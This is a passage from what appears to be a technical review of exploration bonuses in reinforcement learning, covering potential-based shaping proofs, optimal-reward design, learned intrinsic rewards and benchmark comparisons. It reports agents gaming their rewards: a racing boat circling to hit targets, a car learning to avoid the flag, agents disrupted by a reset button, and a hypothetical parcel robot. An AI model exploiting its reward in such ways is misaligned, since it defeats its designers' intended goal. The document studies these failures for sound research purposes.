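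To measure how much a bonus changed behaviour, the researchers compared the share of time agents spent on each square with the share for agents trained without a bonus, then added up the differences. A score of 0 means the shares were identical, and 2 means the two groups visited entirely different squares. Each table cell gives the score for the plain bonus, then for the corrected one.

| Bonus | DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Red and blue doors |
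|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

The correction brought agents closer to the bonus-free agents in only five of the twelve cases. These scores are hard to interpret because two agents trained without a bonus would also differ from each other, and the table does not show by how much. A difference is also not always bad, since two of the ten bonus-free agents never learned DoorKey, and the researchers judged that several agents with bonuses followed better routes than the bonus-free ones.

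The results varied by map. In the four-room map, nearly every bonus lowered the task reward, and agents with entropy or prediction-error bonuses searched the rooms near the start for too long. The correction reduced this. On the map with two doors, agents had to open the red door and then the blue one. The entropy agent seemed to ignore the blue door. With the correction it opened both, but moved erratically. On the same map, all ten agents with the plain count bonus learned the task, but only seven did with the corrected one. On a larger DoorKey map, the correction raised the number of successful agents with the count bonus from four to six.

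Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that agents may not have the time or resources to reach the optimum the theory describes. On this evidence, the correction can undo some of the damage, but within an ordinary training run it doesn't reliably make an agent behave as if it had never received the bonus.

### Learning as a decision over histories

Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling every bonus at the end of an episode, because information gathered in one episode remains useful in the next. They instead treat learning itself as a decision problem, in which a state consists of the agent's physical state and its entire history h. A policy in this problem is a complete learning algorithm, since it chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far.

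The value of such a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the best possible learner could expect from the present physical state if it had learned nothing yet. The value of information is what the history adds to that. Hours of watching static add nothing, but exploring an empty wing of a maze adds something because it leaves the agent a smaller area to search.

A potential in this framework can score the history as well as the physical state:

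F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Theorem 4.2 states that an added reward keeps the best learning algorithm best in every such problem if and only if it has this form. The "if" direction follows from the same cancellation as before, which leaves −φ(h₀). For the "only if" direction, Lidayan and colleagues consider a bonus that departs from the form by Δ on some transition. They construct an environment with two actions, where the action leading to that transition earns Δ/2 less task reward. The departure shifts the comparison by Δ in favour of that action, so the worse action wins by Δ/2.

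This theorem applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm (the paper tests it on simulated slot machines). Ordinary training searches for a good policy for the next episode instead, and there the leftover term returns. For an episode of N steps that begins with history hₜ, the combined return is

G′ = G − φ(hₜ) + γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ)

where G is the task return, and the last potential is the one at the end of the episode. All policies start with the same hₜ, but some may finish with a higher potential than others, and so gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the task.

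Theorem 4.3 limits this advantage when the potential has an upper bound and never falls. For any margin ε > 0, after some point in training, a policy that maximises the combined return comes within ε of the best possible task return. This is because such a potential must level off. Once it has less than ε left to rise, no policy can gain more than ε by raising it, so a policy that gives up more than ε of task return can't maximise the combined return.

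The number of different states visited is one such potential if the environment is finite. The compression-progress reward that Mittal and Gupta measured on fixed test data relied on a similar cancellation, but it only capped the total an agent could earn. Theorem 4.3 limits how much task reward an agent would give up for the bonus.

### Levers, a car and a television

A simple test case has one state and 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the discount factor is 0.9. After 50 levers, pulling an old one gives an added reward of 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, and pulling a new one gives 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1. The new lever's added reward is 0.9 higher, but pulling it also lowers the added reward on every later step by 0.1. Those later reductions have a discounted total of 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9, so over the whole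 future the added reward gives no net advantage to trying a new lever.

An ordinary learner doesn't work out how its history will change later rewards, so the immediate 0.9 can steer it towards new levers. Once it has tried all 100, every pull incurs the same penalty of 10, so the bonus no longer favours any lever. In 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents that relied on random exploration, and still settled on the one that gave a reward.

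Agents given a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls kept switching between the rewarded lever and others. Using natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row would give a bonus of about 23 per step, more than twice the reward from the right lever. A smaller weight on the bonus might have done less damage, but the count potential eventually becomes neutral without such tuning.

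Mountain Car is a harder test because the obvious bonus fails. A car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on one slope, but it lacks the power to drive straight up, so it must first build momentum on the opposite side. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding displacement (the car's distance from the bottom of the valley), with ten runs of each.

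Rewarding displacement directly got the car further uphill early on, but the car later learned to avoid the flag. The bonus was four times the displacement, so it exceeded the 1-point penalty per step whenever the car was more than 0.25 units from the bottom. Reaching the flag would have ended this net gain.

Using displacement as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the flag, but it didn't help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the bonus discouraged the car from rolling back, which it has to do to build momentum, because rolling back lost it the small reward it had earned for climbing.

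The third version used the greatest displacement so far in training. Rolling back doesn't lower this record, so the car could swing between the slopes without losing potential. The record also can't exceed the width of the valley, which satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4.3. The car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus, and it didn't learn to avoid the flag. Lidayan and colleagues smoothed the record over time because the car sometimes set a new one by luck before it could repeat it.

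They also converted curiosity, which doesn't meet the conditions in its usual form. Prediction error rises when an agent watches a noisy television and falls when it looks away. They replaced it with two potentials. The first is an ordinary potential that marks states a fixed model predicts badly. The second records the best accuracy that the agent's learning model has reached on a fixed set of transitions, and static from the television can't raise that accuracy forever.

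In a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end, agents stayed at the television when plain curiosity had a large enough weight. The converted version helped them find the reward sooner. This shows that conversion can work, but the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the row that contained the reward, so the potential guided the agent roughly toward it. A designer who doesn't know where the reward is would have to hope that unfamiliar states lie in its direction.

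### Where the guarantees stop

The proofs make it hard to claim that exploration rewards must corrupt an agent's best policy. But they guarantee less than the word "harmless" suggests, because they cover only agents at or near the best combined return. A learner that gets stuck far from it may still be chasing the bonus. Planning too short a distance ahead can have a similar effect. An agent that looks only 20 steps ahead expects the same profit of 1.64 in front of the television as an agent whose episode ends after 20 steps.

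Theorem 4.3 also guarantees only that the bonus will eventually stop mattering, not that this will happen before the developers stop training. Its proof relies on the potential levelling off along the learner's own history. But if a learner never tries the hundredth lever, its count can stay at 99 forever, even though a different policy could still earn the last bonus. The proof as written also assumes episodes of equal length. When a Mountain Car episode ended early, Lidayan and colleagues had to add the remaining shaping rewards at the final step.

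Safety and usefulness also require separate arguments. A potential of zero everywhere is safe but does nothing, and in Mountain Car even a sensible-looking potential can do little more. The proofs don't help a designer find a useful one. Work by Viteri and colleagues suggests this will be difficult, since several popular bonuses favour uninformative experience even when an agent maximises them exactly.

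The proofs also take the task reward as given. If the task reward is wrong, an exploration reward that preserves its best policy also preserves the mistake. The parcel robot, for example, earned nothing for standing still at night and a tiny bonus for opening parcels. An exactly neutral bonus, such as an ordinary potential or one that the last step cancels, would remove its incentive to open them, leaving opening parcels and standing still worth the same.

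A bonus that satisfies only Theorem 4.3 might not even do that. Suppose the potential is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of parcels the robot has opened. It never falls and stays below 1, as the theorem requires. After a thousand parcels, opening another raises it by only about a millionth, but at night the robot has no task reward to lose by opening it. Continuing to open parcels is consistent with the theorem, because the robot's task return is already the best possible. To rule this out, the designer would have to penalize opening parcels in the task reward.

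## The view that a good training reward should differ from the designer's goal

Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy under the task reward optimal. That guarantee matters less if the agent's memory, planning or training time is too limited for it to find that policy. Some researchers therefore treat the reward as another setting of the agent, like its learning rate. They argue that the designer should pick whichever reward makes the particular agent do the task best, even if a perfect agent given the same reward would do something else.

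### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, but animals find eating, drinking and exploring rewarding in themselves. The paper separates a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole life by the designer's standard, from the reward r that the agent learns from. The best reward is

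r* = arg max_{r∈R} 𝔼_{M∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate rewards, P is the range of environments the agent may face, and h is the history that agent A produces when it learns from r in environment M. To find r* by brute force, a designer trains new agents on each candidate reward in many environments and keeps the reward with the highest average F. If R includes a reward that gives the agent F as it accumulates, r* can't do worse on average than that reward, because the designer could have chosen it.

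An agent can do better on the designer's goal when its training reward differs from that goal. In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's goal, F, counted only the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was about 0.04 per step, and only a narrow range around it worked. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent was rarely thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

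### An agent that plans too few steps ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied the framework to exploration. Their agent lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible. The agent can see the worm but plans only d steps ahead, and the longest trip requires a plan of eight steps. If d is 3 and the worm is further away, every plan the agent considers scores zero, so it moves at random.

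The researchers added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently:

r = β₁·(1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂·(1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. Before weighting by β₂, the bonus for repeating an action is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two, and 0.9 after ten. Unlike the worm, this bonus is always within the agent's planning range. It leads the agent to leave the corridor it has just searched and try the others, until it is close enough to the worm to plan the rest of the route.

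With weights tuned separately for each d, the bonus sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. It made no difference at d = 0, where the agent acts randomly whatever its reward, or at d = 8 and above, where the agent already did as well as possible. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's goal. If so, the case for exploration rewards weakens as agents improve, which fits Byrnes's expectation that developers could eventually turn curiosity off.

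*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) reports a larger effect in a harder version of the task. The agent could plan without a limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on the worm's square, and it kept no record of where it had already looked. Over 10,000 steps, agents rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms, agents that moved at random averaged 60.5, and agents with the best mix of the two rewards averaged 408.7. The food-only agents did worse than the random ones because they kept expecting food where they had found it before, and got stuck.

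Singh and colleagues point out that potential-based shaping wouldn't have solved this, because it would have preserved the policy these agents were stuck on, which looked best under their mistaken model. The agents needed a reward that kept them exploring throughout their lives.

### When a difference counts as an error

In the best mix, eating had a weight of 0.147 and the novelty bonus 0.989. An action the agent hadn't taken for ten steps therefore brought a reward of about 0.89, six times the reward for eating a worm. Agents trained on this mix ate nearly 400 times as many worms as agents rewarded only for eating worms, even though the mix looks seriously misspecified by the usual definition.

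The optimal reward view allows the training reward to differ from the designer's goal. The designer makes an error only by choosing one reward when another available reward would lead the same agent to achieve that goal better. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues distinguish the objective reward, which evaluates an agent's behaviour, from the reward that guides it. A novelty bonus can guide an agent well even if it is a poor measure of the agent's performance.

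This makes the right reward depend on the agent. A forager that remembered every corridor it had searched wouldn't need the novelty bonus, and might waste time on detours to collect it. Designers who improve an agent would therefore have to choose its reward again. Many already choose rewards by trial and error, watching the agent and adjusting the reward. In computational experiments and a study of expert practitioners, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that such rewards can overfit, meaning that they suit one learning algorithm and its settings but not others.

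Changing the environment may do less harm. Sorg and colleagues tuned a reward in a world with a dark room, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart, and tested it in a world where a fan blew the agent away from its food, a worm. Both worlds contained a place that the agent's model predicted badly, and the reward penalised going there. With the transferred reward, the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 with a reward tuned in the windy world and 0.0335 with a reward for food alone. However, the two worlds were very similar, and the agent was the same in both.

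The formula also measures only the agent's behavior, not the motives it acquires. Singh and colleagues mention experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring an unfamiliar space to eating. They regard such curiosity as a built-in drive that lasts as long as hunger does, and their framework explains why evolution would produce it. But people who hold the pessimistic view fear an agent that values novelty as an end, and the framework would select such an agent if it also ate the most worms.

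### Learning the reward from task return

Brute-force search is slow. One early experiment compared 54,000 rewards for a grid with just two boxes of food. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward a little at a time during the agent's life. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn with neural networks. One network, with weights θ, chooses actions, and another, with weights η, produces the extra reward. Training alternates between two updates:

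θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_combined(θ)

η′ = η + β∇_η J_task(θ′)

J is the expected return, and α and β are step sizes (β is not the bonus weight here). The first update changes the policy to earn more combined reward. The second calculates how a small change in the extra reward would have altered the policy produced by the first update, and how that would have altered the task return. It then moves the extra reward in the direction that raises task return.

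The learned reward improved results on all 15 Atari games tested. However, the researchers reported the best of up to 24 settings for the learned reward on each game and left the ordinary agent at its default settings, which probably exaggerates the benefit. In a fairer test on simulated robots, with no tuning for individual robots, the learned reward improved results on four of five and worsened them on one. On three of the five, agents did about as well when they trained on the learned reward alone and never received the task reward directly, because the learned reward already contained enough information about the task.

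A reward for exploration can also emerge without anyone designing it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a reward over many lifetimes, each with a new, untrained agent, and judged it by the task reward collected over the entire lifetime. In one set of rooms, the agent had 200 episodes to find an invisible goal and keep returning to it. The goal moved only between lifetimes. The learned reward rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, then for going straight back to it. Count and prediction-error bonuses kept distracting agents that had already found the goal.

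The learned reward also worked for agents with reversed controls and for agents that used a different learning algorithm, so it hadn't overfitted to one learner. But it stopped encouraging exploration because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal. In rooms with a second, better goal, the reward would probably discourage the agent from looking for it.

These methods address part of the pessimistic argument. Its second premise was that no outside standard shows which exploration reward is right, but these methods use task return as that standard. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such methods when a designer's prior knowledge may be unreliable, because they check the added reward by its effect on a reference criterion.

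The check is only as reliable as its criterion. Zheng and colleagues limited each change in an Atari score to between −1 and 1, so a prize of 1,000 points counted the same as a prize of 1. Under that criterion, an extra reward that led an agent to ten small prizes would score higher than one that led it to a single huge prize. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original reward as one "which we have no control over". That suits research on standard test problems, which come with rewards, but developers of real applications have to write their own, as Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

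A search would not penalize an exploration reward that led the parcel robot to open parcels at night, because the robot's task return would be just as high. If opening parcels also taught the robot something that made it sort faster, the search would rank that reward higher.

### A preregistered search and a missing button

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward found by search stays useful outside the conditions of the search. In an earlier study of a hand-designed reward, Metoyer's agents had learned to press a reset button instead of solving their task. The new study used small grid puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. Metoyer published the search procedure and the planned tests before the search began, so the tests could not be chosen to suit the results.

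Each candidate reward gives the agent four needs: to see a new view, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close something. Each need h starts an episode at 0.5, may grow over time, and falls when the matching event occurs. The exploration reward is the resulting fall in

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

The main search selected a reward with a weight of 0.632 on picking things up. The first pickup of an episode reduced the need to pick things up from 0.5 to zero and gave a reward of 0.632 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16. The need never grew back, so later pickups gave no reward.

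An evolutionary search and a random search each tried 120 candidates. Metoyer trained three agents per candidate on each of two tasks, for a total of 1,440 training runs, then used another 120 runs to retest the three best candidates from each search. Each candidate's score was its mean area, which is the success rate averaged over all of training, so 1 would mean success from the start. The retest was needed because the best evolutionary candidate's score fell from 0.707 to 0.587 with new agents.

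The final comparison used 20 new agents for each reward and task. KeyCorridor played no part in the search.

| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| With the random-search winner | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| With the evolutionary winner | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| With Metoyer's earlier hand-designed reward | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

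The best reward from the evolutionary search clearly helped on KeyCorridor, a task not used in the search. But this was only one task, and only 4 of the 20 agents trained with that reward learned to solve it reliably, compared with all 20 under the hand-designed reward. The hand-designed reward had an advantage on KeyCorridor because Metoyer had set it to count only picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it counted picking up any object and opening any door, it did much worse than the rewards found by search.

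Metoyer then changed an action that had done nothing into a free reset, which set all four needs to zero and rewarded the agent for the fall in V. New agents trained on DoorKey with the evolutionary winner scored 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it. All 20 solved the task without the reset, but only 4 did with it. Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the weights, since using the reset at the start of an episode gives an immediate reward of 0.64.

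The reset barely increased the exploration reward that agents earned. They averaged 0.637 per episode with the button and 0.592 without it, and the total can't exceed 0.64 in either case. An agent could still earn more by pressing the button once and then solving the task than by pressing it and failing, but after the press, the exploration reward no longer guided it towards the solution. The needs to pick up, drop and open things stayed at zero, so picking up the first key and opening the first door earned no exploration reward.

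The agents don't seem to have learned to favor the button, either. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9 percent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would. They behaved more like agents that had learned very little. They scored below agents with no exploration reward (0.136 against 0.286), although Metoyer didn't plan a formal test of that comparison.

### What selection by results can catch

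If the training environments had included the reset, a reward that collapsed this badly would have scored poorly and probably not been selected. The same is true of a reward that makes agents watch a noisy television. Selection can also eliminate rewards that only slow learning, which proofs about the best policy don't cover. Metoyer recommends adding foreseeable exploits such as resets to the environments used for selection. This helps only with exploits somebody has thought of, and the key-revealing machine that Yudkowsky proposed shows how easily a designer can miss one.

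A search can also keep a reward that failed in some of the tested environments, because it compares averages. Suppose that without a bonus, agents reach their goal in half of all buildings. With the bonus, they reach it in 90 percent of buildings that have no television, but never in a building that has one. If a fraction p of buildings have televisions, the bonus gives a higher average whenever 0.9(1 − p) > 0.5, which is true for any p below about 44 percent. A designer who considers failure in front of a television especially harmful has to include that harm in the task return, or it won't affect which reward the search selects.

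Cost is another limit. Metoyer's 1,560 search and retest runs cost only about $22 in computing because the puzzles are tiny. A developer who can afford only one full-sized training run would have to choose a reward using smaller agents and hope that it suits the large one. It might not, since the novelty bonus in the foraging experiments helped short-sighted agents but stopped helping once they could plan eight steps ahead.

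## Does free choice make errors more likely than in task rewards?

Outside ready-made test problems, designers freely choose both the task reward and the exploration reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they create the task reward by turning an abstract goal into numbers that a learning algorithm can use. The pessimistic argument instead takes the task reward as given and treats only the exploration reward as a free choice. Designers may still make more mistakes with one reward than with the other, or have more trouble noticing them.

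### A boat that never finishes its race

Even a ready-made score can be the wrong objective. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players usually try to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

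This looks like a simple error in a task reward, but DeepMind (2020) classifies the points as a shaping reward, given for progress towards finishing, and says they changed the best policy because they weren't potential-based. Both readings are fair. If finishing the race is the task, the points are an extra reward that somebody chose to help players along, much like an exploration reward. So the boat can count as evidence against either type of reward, depending on how one defines the task.

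Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the idea that any written reward may be wrong. In the optimal reward framework, the training reward differs from the designer's goal because the agent is limited. Here it differs because the designer is. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

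P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β·𝔼[w*·φ(ξ)])

Here w* is what the designer wants, w̃ is the reward the designer writes, M is the training environment, and ξ is the route a robot would take there under w̃. The features φ(ξ) record, for example, how much grass the route crosses. A larger β means a more skilful designer (it isn't the bonus weight here). A robot that knows this rule can infer from the written reward what goals the designer might have had.

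The researchers tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. In one version, the written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, but the test maps also contained 5 percent lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that worked backwards from the written reward inferred that many penalties for lava would fit the training map equally well. It planned for the worst of them and drove into lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally.

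Forgetting about lava when designing a task reward is the same kind of mistake as tuning an exploration bonus in buildings without a television. In both cases, the designer judged the reward by how the agent behaved in familiar situations, and the agent then met an unfamiliar one.

An exploration reward is weaker evidence of what its designer wants than even a flawed task reward, because it mainly reflects what the agent is bad at. In the foraging experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best reward gave novelty far more weight than eating. A robot that assumed the designer had written this reward for a capable planner would wrongly conclude that the designer cared far more about novelty than eating.

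### What each reward can be checked against

A designer can test an exploration reward by training agents with and without it and comparing their task returns. There is no further score against which to check the task reward in this way. OpenAI's suggested remedies for the boat-racing agent all use outside information, such as human demonstrations, human ratings of the agent's behaviour, or the usual goals of similar games. OpenAI adds that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles.

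The random network distillation (RND) paper by Burda and colleagues shows how well the comparison can work for a bonus. Besides RND, they tested a forecasting bonus, which rewards errors in predicting the fixed random network's output one step ahead. The two agents with a bonus were otherwise identical.

| Game | No bonus | RND bonus | Forecasting bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 |
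| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the forecasting bonus kept moving between two rooms. It scored 400, compared with 2,497 for the agent with no bonus, so the failure is easy to see. But the same bonus helped on Venture, where the agent did poorly without it, so a designer has to repeat the comparison for every new task.

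Many designers don't build this comparison into training. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most methods still use a fixed, hand-tuned weight and don't enforce consistency between the bonus and long-term task return. Common precautions such as clipping large bonuses keep the numbers stable but don't test whether the bonus helps with the task.

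### When curiosity happens to fit the task

If designers choose exploration rewards without regard to the task, we would expect the rewards to match it only by luck. In a large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues measured how often a match occurs across 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for instance, giving an agent 1 point for every step it stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

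Agents rewarded only for prediction error outscored random play in 70 to 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how the system summarised the screen. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and so harder to predict, while losing the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore gets more reward by hitting bricks and staying alive, and it scores points by doing so.

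Random play is a low standard, though, and the curious agents did not beat it in at least a quarter of the games. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey they could do worse than random. Burda and colleagues attribute much of the agreement between curiosity and the games' own rewards elsewhere to how designers lay out games.

In some tasks, free choice does no harm because the agent can earn the exploration bonus only by doing the task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* analyses an idealised memory task in which an agent must reproduce a sequence of tokens, and each additional correct token can only add to the bonus. The paper proves that adding a non-negative bonus based on past observations leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever the bonus's weight. If the task reward comes only rarely, the proof also requires a discount factor close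 enough to 1.

Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A designer who compared these agents only with agents that had no bonus, which never found the goal even without the television, would still think the bonus was a success. The designer would also have to try a better bonus to find out how much the television slowed learning.

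### Gains on one game and losses on others

In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested whether a bonus that works on one game works on others. They added four bonuses in turn to the same learning agent: two pseudo-counts, prediction error and RND. They compared these with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action now and then.

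At the time, researchers usually tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, and Ali Taïga and colleagues first did the same. On that game, pseudo-counts and RND averaged close to 5,000 points, far above ε-greedy. On six other games considered hard to explore, the bonuses had no visible advantage, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. Across 60 games, they raised scores on a few and lowered them on others by about as much. The methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse across the full set.

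Poor tuning might have explained the results, so the researchers retuned one pseudo-count method and RND on five other games. The pseudo-count method's advantage over ε-greedy on Seaquest grew from 120 to 140 percent, but the overall results stayed the same. Training for five times as long didn't help either.

These results suggest that a designer can't assume a plausible bonus will be harmless. They don't show how often a bonus leads to a wrong objective, because an agent can also lose points by exploring for too long, even if it would eventually stop.

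Later work has still not produced a bonus that suits every task. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) again found that the bonuses it compared performed about equally well on Montezuma's Revenge, but a count bonus did better than RND when the game's controls became less reliable. In *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge, while E3B, a bonus for novelty within a single episode, did poorly. E3B did better than RND in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Multiplying the two bonuses gave steadier results, though not always the best ones.

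The best result for exploration bonuses comes from *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023), which reports superhuman scores on all eight hard-exploration Atari games it tested. Those games didn't include the random control delays that trapped the forecasting agent between two rooms.

Newer tests by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues in 2025 and Metoyer in 2026 used much smaller worlds than these Atari experiments, but the effect of a bonus also varied from one map to the next.

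### Making task return part of training

Chen, Hong and colleagues made the comparison with task return part of the learning algorithm in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). They first measured the problem on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs of each method on each game. An agent with RND had an estimated 0.49 probability of outscoring one without it.

They also tried different bonus weights on a selection of games and found none that worked on all of them. A bonus about as large as the task reward helped a lot on James Bond but hurt performance on Yars' Revenge. Researchers regard James Bond as easy to explore, so a designer would probably have set its bonus too low.

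Their remedy trains two policies together, one on the task reward alone and one on

r = (1 + α)·r_task + e

where e already includes its weight. If the second policy earns less task return than the first, the algorithm raises α, which makes the bonus matter less. If the second policy earns more, α falls. The aim is a policy that collects as much bonus as it can without giving up any task return.

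In a small grid example, the goal is at the top of the map, and coloured dots appear at random places along a corridor at the bottom, so the corridor keeps producing novelty. Agents with plain RND wandered along the corridor and did worse than agents without a bonus. With the new method, α fell for the first half a million steps while agents looked for the goal, and rose after about a million steps, once they had found it.

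On the Atari games, the method raised the probability of beating an agent without a bonus from 0.49 to 0.65. It also had a 0.59 probability of beating a simpler method that faded the bonus on a fixed schedule. On Carnival, α fell late in training, which increased exploration, and the score then jumped. A schedule that always reduces exploration would therefore have been wrong for that game.

This suggests that an algorithm can use task return to detect and correct much of the damage that bonuses do in Atari games. The correction is only approximate, because the algorithm compares the agent with a companion that is also still learning. Early tests with a prediction-error bonus also gave less consistent gains. In the case of the boat, a constraint on task return would have favored circling in the lagoon, because circling earned more points than racing.

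### Judging exploration by what it reveals

A designer can also judge an exploration reward by what the agent finds out. Viteri and colleagues say that one agent explores at least as well as another if someone with only the first agent's records could generate realistic records for the second agent, whatever the world is like.

In the alarm machine example, the records of an agent that inspects at startup can replace those of an agent that plays with the display, but not vice versa. Someone who has only the playing agent's records must guess whether the alarm will ever ring, and in the worst case will be wrong half the time. If an agent inspects with probability s, the worst-case error rate is (1 − s)/2.

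A rough calculation shows why a count bonus is higher for playing with the display than for inspecting. If the bonus for each observation is 1/√n on its nth appearance, an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros over 1,000 steps and receives a little over 60. A playing agent also sees zeros on the 500 steps when it checks the alarm, but it can divide the other 500 between two further labels, for a total above 100. Rewards for surprise are also higher with the display, because its random colours never become predictable, and so are rewards for empowerment.

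Comparing task returns would expose these failures only if the task depended on the alarm. A designer who trained an agent to explore before assigning it tasks might not discover the gap until the agent needed the answer.

With discounting, rewards for changes in belief all favour inspection here, but some fail elsewhere. Viteri and colleagues describe a choice between learning four random bits at once and learning three of them one at a time but never the fourth. Information gain gives a reward of 4 for the first option and 3 for the second. Another reward sums the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities for the 16 possibilities. It gives 1.875 for learning all four bits at once but 1 for each bit learned separately, so the option that teaches the agent less gets the higher reward, 3.

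Information gain avoids this because its total depends only on where the agent's beliefs start and end. Viteri and colleagues prove that such rewards succeed under four main conditions:

- The number of possible worlds, actions and observations is finite.
- The agent starts by giving every possible world some probability.
- The return counts later rewards in full, without discounting.
- The total reward equals the expected change in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs, meaning that a mixture of two different beliefs always scores below the matching average of their scores.

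Then a policy that explores strictly better always earns more. The finite number of worlds matters because it means a small average error limits the error in every world. If the least likely world has a probability of 1 percent, an average error of 0.1 percent means an error of at most 10 percent in that world.

The alarm could ring after any delay, so the machine has infinitely many possible worlds. After a long enough silence, an agent that skipped inspection is almost certain that the alarm will never ring. Over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy therefore gains the same two bits of information, so the reward favours inspection only with discounting or a fixed time limit.

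Information gain is also hard to obtain in practice. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) examines a range of curiosity rewards that a designer could compute from a trained model's predictions, without access to beliefs about how the environment works. It proves that none of them can identify information gain in general over a finite period. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every improvement in exploration for any set of possible worlds, but there is no general method for computing it.

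Exploration rewards therefore do have a standard of their own, contrary to the pessimistic argument. But designers usually can't measure how well a bonus meets it, so they choose bonuses that are easy to compute.

### Mistakes that leave the task score intact

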